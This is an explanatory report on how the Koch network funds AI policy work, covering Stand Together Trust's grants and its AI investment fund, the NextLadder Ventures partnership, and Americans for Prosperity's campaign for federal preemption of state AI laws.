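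The University of Kentucky Senate's *Background Concerns about Koch Foundation Support* (2016), a paper on Koch gifts elsewhere, quotes a blunter account of the earlier terms, in which the donors would not pay unless the university hired the kind of faculty they wanted. It also quotes a 2011 memo by an interim dean, who warned that once a donor and a department settle a gift agreement, it "becomes invisible in the faculty governance process". That warning still applies to the current agreements, because a promise to follow normal procedures does not help much if the choice of which professor and mission to fund comes before those procedures begin.

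Donors ordinarily choose like-minded scholars, which is different from telling them what to conclude. The Florida agreement is strong evidence that the foundation does not now control hiring, at least on paper, but weak evidence against the milder charge that it shapes a field by choosing whom to pay. The New York center fits that charge less well because the Knight Foundation matched the grant and several other philanthropies supported the same work.

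The foundation has also responded to its critics with openness. In July 2018, a few months after the controversy at George Mason, it announced that it would publish its multi-year agreements with universities, according to The Atlantic's *Here's How Colleges Are Spending Money From the Koch Foundation* (2018). The foundation says it was the first in the United States to do so.

The Charles Koch Foundation's *Major Grant Agreements* lists 35 agreements, including those with Florida, New York University and Nebraska, but omits the $4 million UCLA grant. That may be an oversight, since the foundation linked to the UCLA agreement when it announced the gift. The opening of the contract is also in *Grant Agreement* (2020) on Law Insider, a commercial database. The two AI grants to Arizona State are missing too, although the foundation does not define "major" and may not count them. A more serious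 gap is that only one of the 35 agreements, with Dartmouth College in 2022, is later than 2020. The only George Mason agreement on the list is from 2019, although the university's foundation received $23.7 million in 2024.

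## Artificial intelligence in the wider Koch network

Charles Koch's other organizations have done far more on AI than the Charles Koch Foundation. Stand Together Trust, a grantmaking charity, supports think tanks that work on AI and has put money into an AI investment fund. Americans for Prosperity, which, unlike a charity, may lobby without limit, campaigns for fewer AI rules.

### The technology policy team

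The network's technology policy staff worked at the Charles Koch Institute, the charity that split from the foundation in 2011. Jesse Blumenthal was vice president for technology and innovation at both the institute and Stand Together. Silicon Flatirons' short profile, *Jesse Blumenthal*, does not mention AI but says he focused on technology's effect on culture, free speech and association online, and "regulatory barriers to innovation" in fields from antitrust to health care.

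Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, was the institute's senior research fellow for technology. He had previously been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. Stand Together Trust's *Neil Chilson* describes his research as guiding the institute's efforts to "understand and promote the legal and cultural frameworks" that best help people innovate. In its call for technology proposals, the foundation had a similar aim but asked scholars only to study such frameworks, not to promote them.

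Brian Hooks ran the institute, the foundation and Stand Together, according to InfluenceWatch's *Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation*. He presumably knew about both the policy team and the foundation's technology grants, but neither Blumenthal's profile nor Chilson's mentions a role in choosing those grants.

Chilson moved from Stand Together to the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, which the foundation also funds, and then to the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. He is its head of AI policy and has testified on AI before both houses of Congress, according to *About Neil*, a biography on the Congress website. The institute's founder, Christopher Koopman, also came from the center, which he helped launch in 2018, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*.

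### Stand Together Trust's grants and investments

The Abundance Institute's substantial Koch funding comes from Stand Together Trust, which gave it $5,720,600 in 2024. This was the Trust's fourth-largest grant that year, after grants to two education groups and a free speech group. The Trust labeled the money "general operating", so the return does not show how much of it paid for Chilson's AI work. The institute was not among the eleven recipients of at least $1 million from the Charles Koch Foundation that year.

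The Trust also supported several other organizations known for technology policy:

| Recipient | Kind of payment | Amount in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | Grant | $5,720,600 |
| Trust Ventures AI Fund | Investment | $4,500,000 |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | Grant | $395,318 |
| TechFreedom | Grant | $280,000 |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Grant | $220,000 |
| R Street Institute | Grant | $215,908 |
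| Technology Policy Institute | Grant | $80,000 |
| Information Technology and Innovation Foundation | Grant | $10,885 |

The seven grants total $6.9 million, about 5 percent of the Trust's grants to US organizations. The same crude method gives $1.64 million for the Charles Koch Foundation's 2024 list, roughly a quarter as much. Both figures are guesses, because R Street works on much besides technology and the Trust's grants to universities such as Stanford and Arizona State could include technology research. Even so, the Trust's largest technology recipient specializes in the subject, while the foundation's is a large university.

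Trust Ventures AI Fund is the only recipient in the table with AI in its name. The Trust owned 99.79 percent of the fund, a stake worth $6.3 million at the end of 2024, and described the fund's activity only as "investments". The money is probably closer to venture capital than to policy research funding.

Koch network support for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, is less certain. In December 2025, DeSmog, a news site that campaigns on climate change, named Stand Together Trust among the think tank's supporters in *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*. DeSmog gives no amount or date, and the Trust listed no grant to the think tank in 2024. The support may have come in another year or through an intermediary.

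### NextLadder Ventures

Stand Together also helped start NextLadder Ventures, which plans to spend more than $1 billion over 15 years on technology for low-income Americans. The other founding funders are the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group, Valhalla Foundation and the hedge fund founder John Overdeck. Ballmer Group's announcement, *National Philanthropies Join Forces to Advance Economic Mobility and Access to Opportunity* (2025), says NextLadder will offer grants, equity investments and financing that recipients repay out of revenue. The funders want tools both for people facing a job loss or a health crisis and for the social workers and legal aid lawyers who help them.

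The Associated Press' *Funders commit $1B toward developing AI tools for frontline workers* (2025) gives examples of software that might match people with help after an eviction or let a parole officer close cases where only paperwork remains. The AI company Anthropic committed about $1.5 million a year to the partnership, including access to its Claude models and help from its staff. NextLadder has since begun to invest, according to the Valhalla Foundation.

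The funders declined to tell the Associated Press how much each was giving, so Stand Together's share is unknown. Spread evenly over 15 years, the five funders' combined $1 billion is about $67 million a year, slightly more than the Charles Koch Foundation gave in grants in 2024.

It is also unclear which Stand Together organization is paying. The announcement describes Stand Together only as a "philanthropic community", and Hooks, who spoke for it, did not mention the foundation. If the foundation pays for any of this, the grants or investments should appear in its tax returns for 2025 or later.

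The Associated Press also cited researchers who advise checking whether AI works reliably enough in high-stakes settings before using it there. Hooks replied that it would be "unacceptable" to deprive struggling people of the best technology, and that tools that do not work for frontline workers will fail. The second point is not very reassuring, because although caseworkers can stop using bad software, people on parole cannot choose which software their parole officers use.

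### What Americans for Prosperity wants

Americans for Prosperity set out its AI policy on March 14, 2025, in comments to the federal office collecting ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan* (2025), by technology analyst James Czerniawski and energy policy fellow Faith Burns, argues that AI crosses state borders, so separate rules in each state would raise costs and stifle competition. It counts more than 800 state proposals that year, a figure that does not show how many became law. It discusses two state bills in detail, one that Colorado had passed and one that California's governor had vetoed.

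The paper asked the White House to push for a moratorium that would give Congress and federal regulators a "learning period". It argued that policymakers should understand AI before writing new rules for it, and that many existing laws already apply to it. It cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent, though an imperfect one, since that law concerned taxes rather than safety or consumer protection. Congress also made the law permanent in 2016, which gives some reason to worry that a temporary pause on AI rules might never end.

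Their other proposals included regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules, and a fast-track program for AI in health care modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. They opposed restrictions on open-source AI and preferred to punish specific harms after the fact. Their argument on open source relied partly on comments that Chilson had written with a colleague at the Abundance Institute.

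Much of the document concerns electricity. Data centers already used about 2 percent of US power, and it cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that their demand would grow 160 percent by 2030. Americans for Prosperity wanted to expand supply to meet that demand, mainly by speeding up permits for energy projects. It also suggested leasing federal land for data centers, although it acknowledged that water is scarce in parts of the West.

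When the administration published its plan that July, Brent Gardner, the chief government affairs officer of Americans for Prosperity, praised it. In *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025), the group also repeated its request that the administration work with Congress to write such policies into law, since a later president can easily undo executive action.

In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, an open letter of January 28, 2026, Americans for Prosperity and 42 other signatories asked Congress to temporarily override some state AI laws. They argued that a few states could otherwise set the rules for the whole country, and that large companies can absorb the cost of complying with many different laws more easily than startups can. They denied that they wanted to leave AI unregulated, and said existing laws would still apply while Congress worked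 out a national framework. They did not say which state laws Congress should override or for how long.

Those omissions matter because Congress might override the state laws and then fail to replace them. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reported that by June Congress had stalled on federal AI rules while states continued to pass their own. The newer state bills were narrower than earlier ones, covering subjects such as children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and preventing AI-caused catastrophes. That weakens the complaint that state laws are broad and vague, but not the complaint that they differ from state to state. The dispute was still going on in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends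 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The letter shows how money and people connect these groups. Americans for Prosperity led the effort, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. Chilson signed for the Abundance Institute, and Czerniawski, who had left Americans for Prosperity by then, signed for the Consumer Choice Center. At least nine of the 43 signatories received grants from Stand Together Trust in 2024. These grants totaled $7.6 million, three quarters of which went to the Abundance Institute.

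This does not mean the Trust paid for the letter. It bars recipients from using its grants for lobbying, and most of the signatories do not appear on its 2024 list. They include large trade associations, such as the Consumer Technology Association, which have their own reasons to want a single national rule.

### Whether the agenda serves Koch, Inc.

DeSmog argues that Koch, Inc. could profit from what Americans for Prosperity is asking for. The company owns refineries and pipelines, so it stands to gain if AI raises demand for fuel and the government makes pipelines easier to build. In October 2025, it said its real estate arm had begun building data centers in cities including Chicago, Kansas City and Atlanta. It also partners with the AI software company C3 AI and led a $125 million investment in Mesosphere, a cloud computing startup.

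Most of DeSmog's evidence that Americans for Prosperity favors fossil fuels comes from outside the March submission. Burns and Czerniawski also mentioned renewables, batteries and small nuclear reactors in that submission. The group spent $20 million campaigning for Trump's 2025 tax law, which cut clean energy credits, and it has promoted faster permits as a way to build pipelines and export more gas. DeSmog contrasts this with industry data showing that nearly 80 percent of planned US electricity projects involve wind or solar. The group would have had good reason to defend those projects if speed were its only concern.

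The group's free-market principles could explain much of the same record. A libertarian might oppose tax credits for any kind of energy, and Charles Koch funded free-market advocacy long before anyone built data centers for AI. DeSmog's documents cannot be used to distinguish conviction from commercial interest, since both are reasons to support deregulation. DeSmog also does not estimate how much Koch, Inc. might earn, and neither the company nor Americans for Prosperity answered its request for comment.

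The group's founder owns a large energy company, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody acted on it. Burns and Czerniawski did not mention his company in the March submission, though officials reading it would have had good reason to want to know.

DeSmog connects the Charles Koch Foundation to the AI Action Plan through Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan at the White House. Ball had earlier been a fellow at the Mercatus Center, which has received millions of dollars from the foundation, and he later joined the Foundation for American Innovation. The connection is weak, because DeSmog does not show that the foundation's money paid for Ball's fellowship or that the foundation had any say in the plan.

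### What shared directors prove

The foundation and Stand Together Trust share most of their leadership. All four of the Trust's directors in 2024, Dale Gibbens, Brian Hooks, Chase Koch and David Robertson, also sat on the foundation's board. Counting Derek Johnson, the Trust's executive director, five of the foundation's seven directors held posts at the Trust by the end of the year.

The same people can therefore decide whether a grant comes from the foundation or the Trust, so the foundation's small number of AI grants may not mean that its directors have little interest in AI. They may prefer to support university research through one organization and policy groups through the other, which would also fit the stricter limits on lobbying by private foundations.

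The Trust and the foundation may also share a parent. The Trust has a "Class A member" that can approve its major transactions and ratify the election or removal of its directors. The Trust does not name this member, but it may be Stand Together Fellowships, which the Trust appears to list as the foundation's controlling entity.

Although the Trust and the foundation share directors, their grants are separate. Each organization has its own assets and must report its own spending. The Trust's filing suggests that the foundation did not directly finance the Trust's AI work in 2024. The Trust received $113 million from related organizations that year: $63 million from the Charles Koch Charitable Fund and $50 million from the Stand Together Foundation. Despite its similar name, the Charles Koch Charitable Fund is a separate private foundation from the Charles Koch Foundation, with its own tax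 number, 85-4058882.

The link to Americans for Prosperity is weaker, since the foundation's return shows that it gave the group no grants in 2024. The Trust gave $745,504 to the group's charitable arm, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. That grant may have paid for research or education on any subject, and the Trust's return does not connect it to AI.
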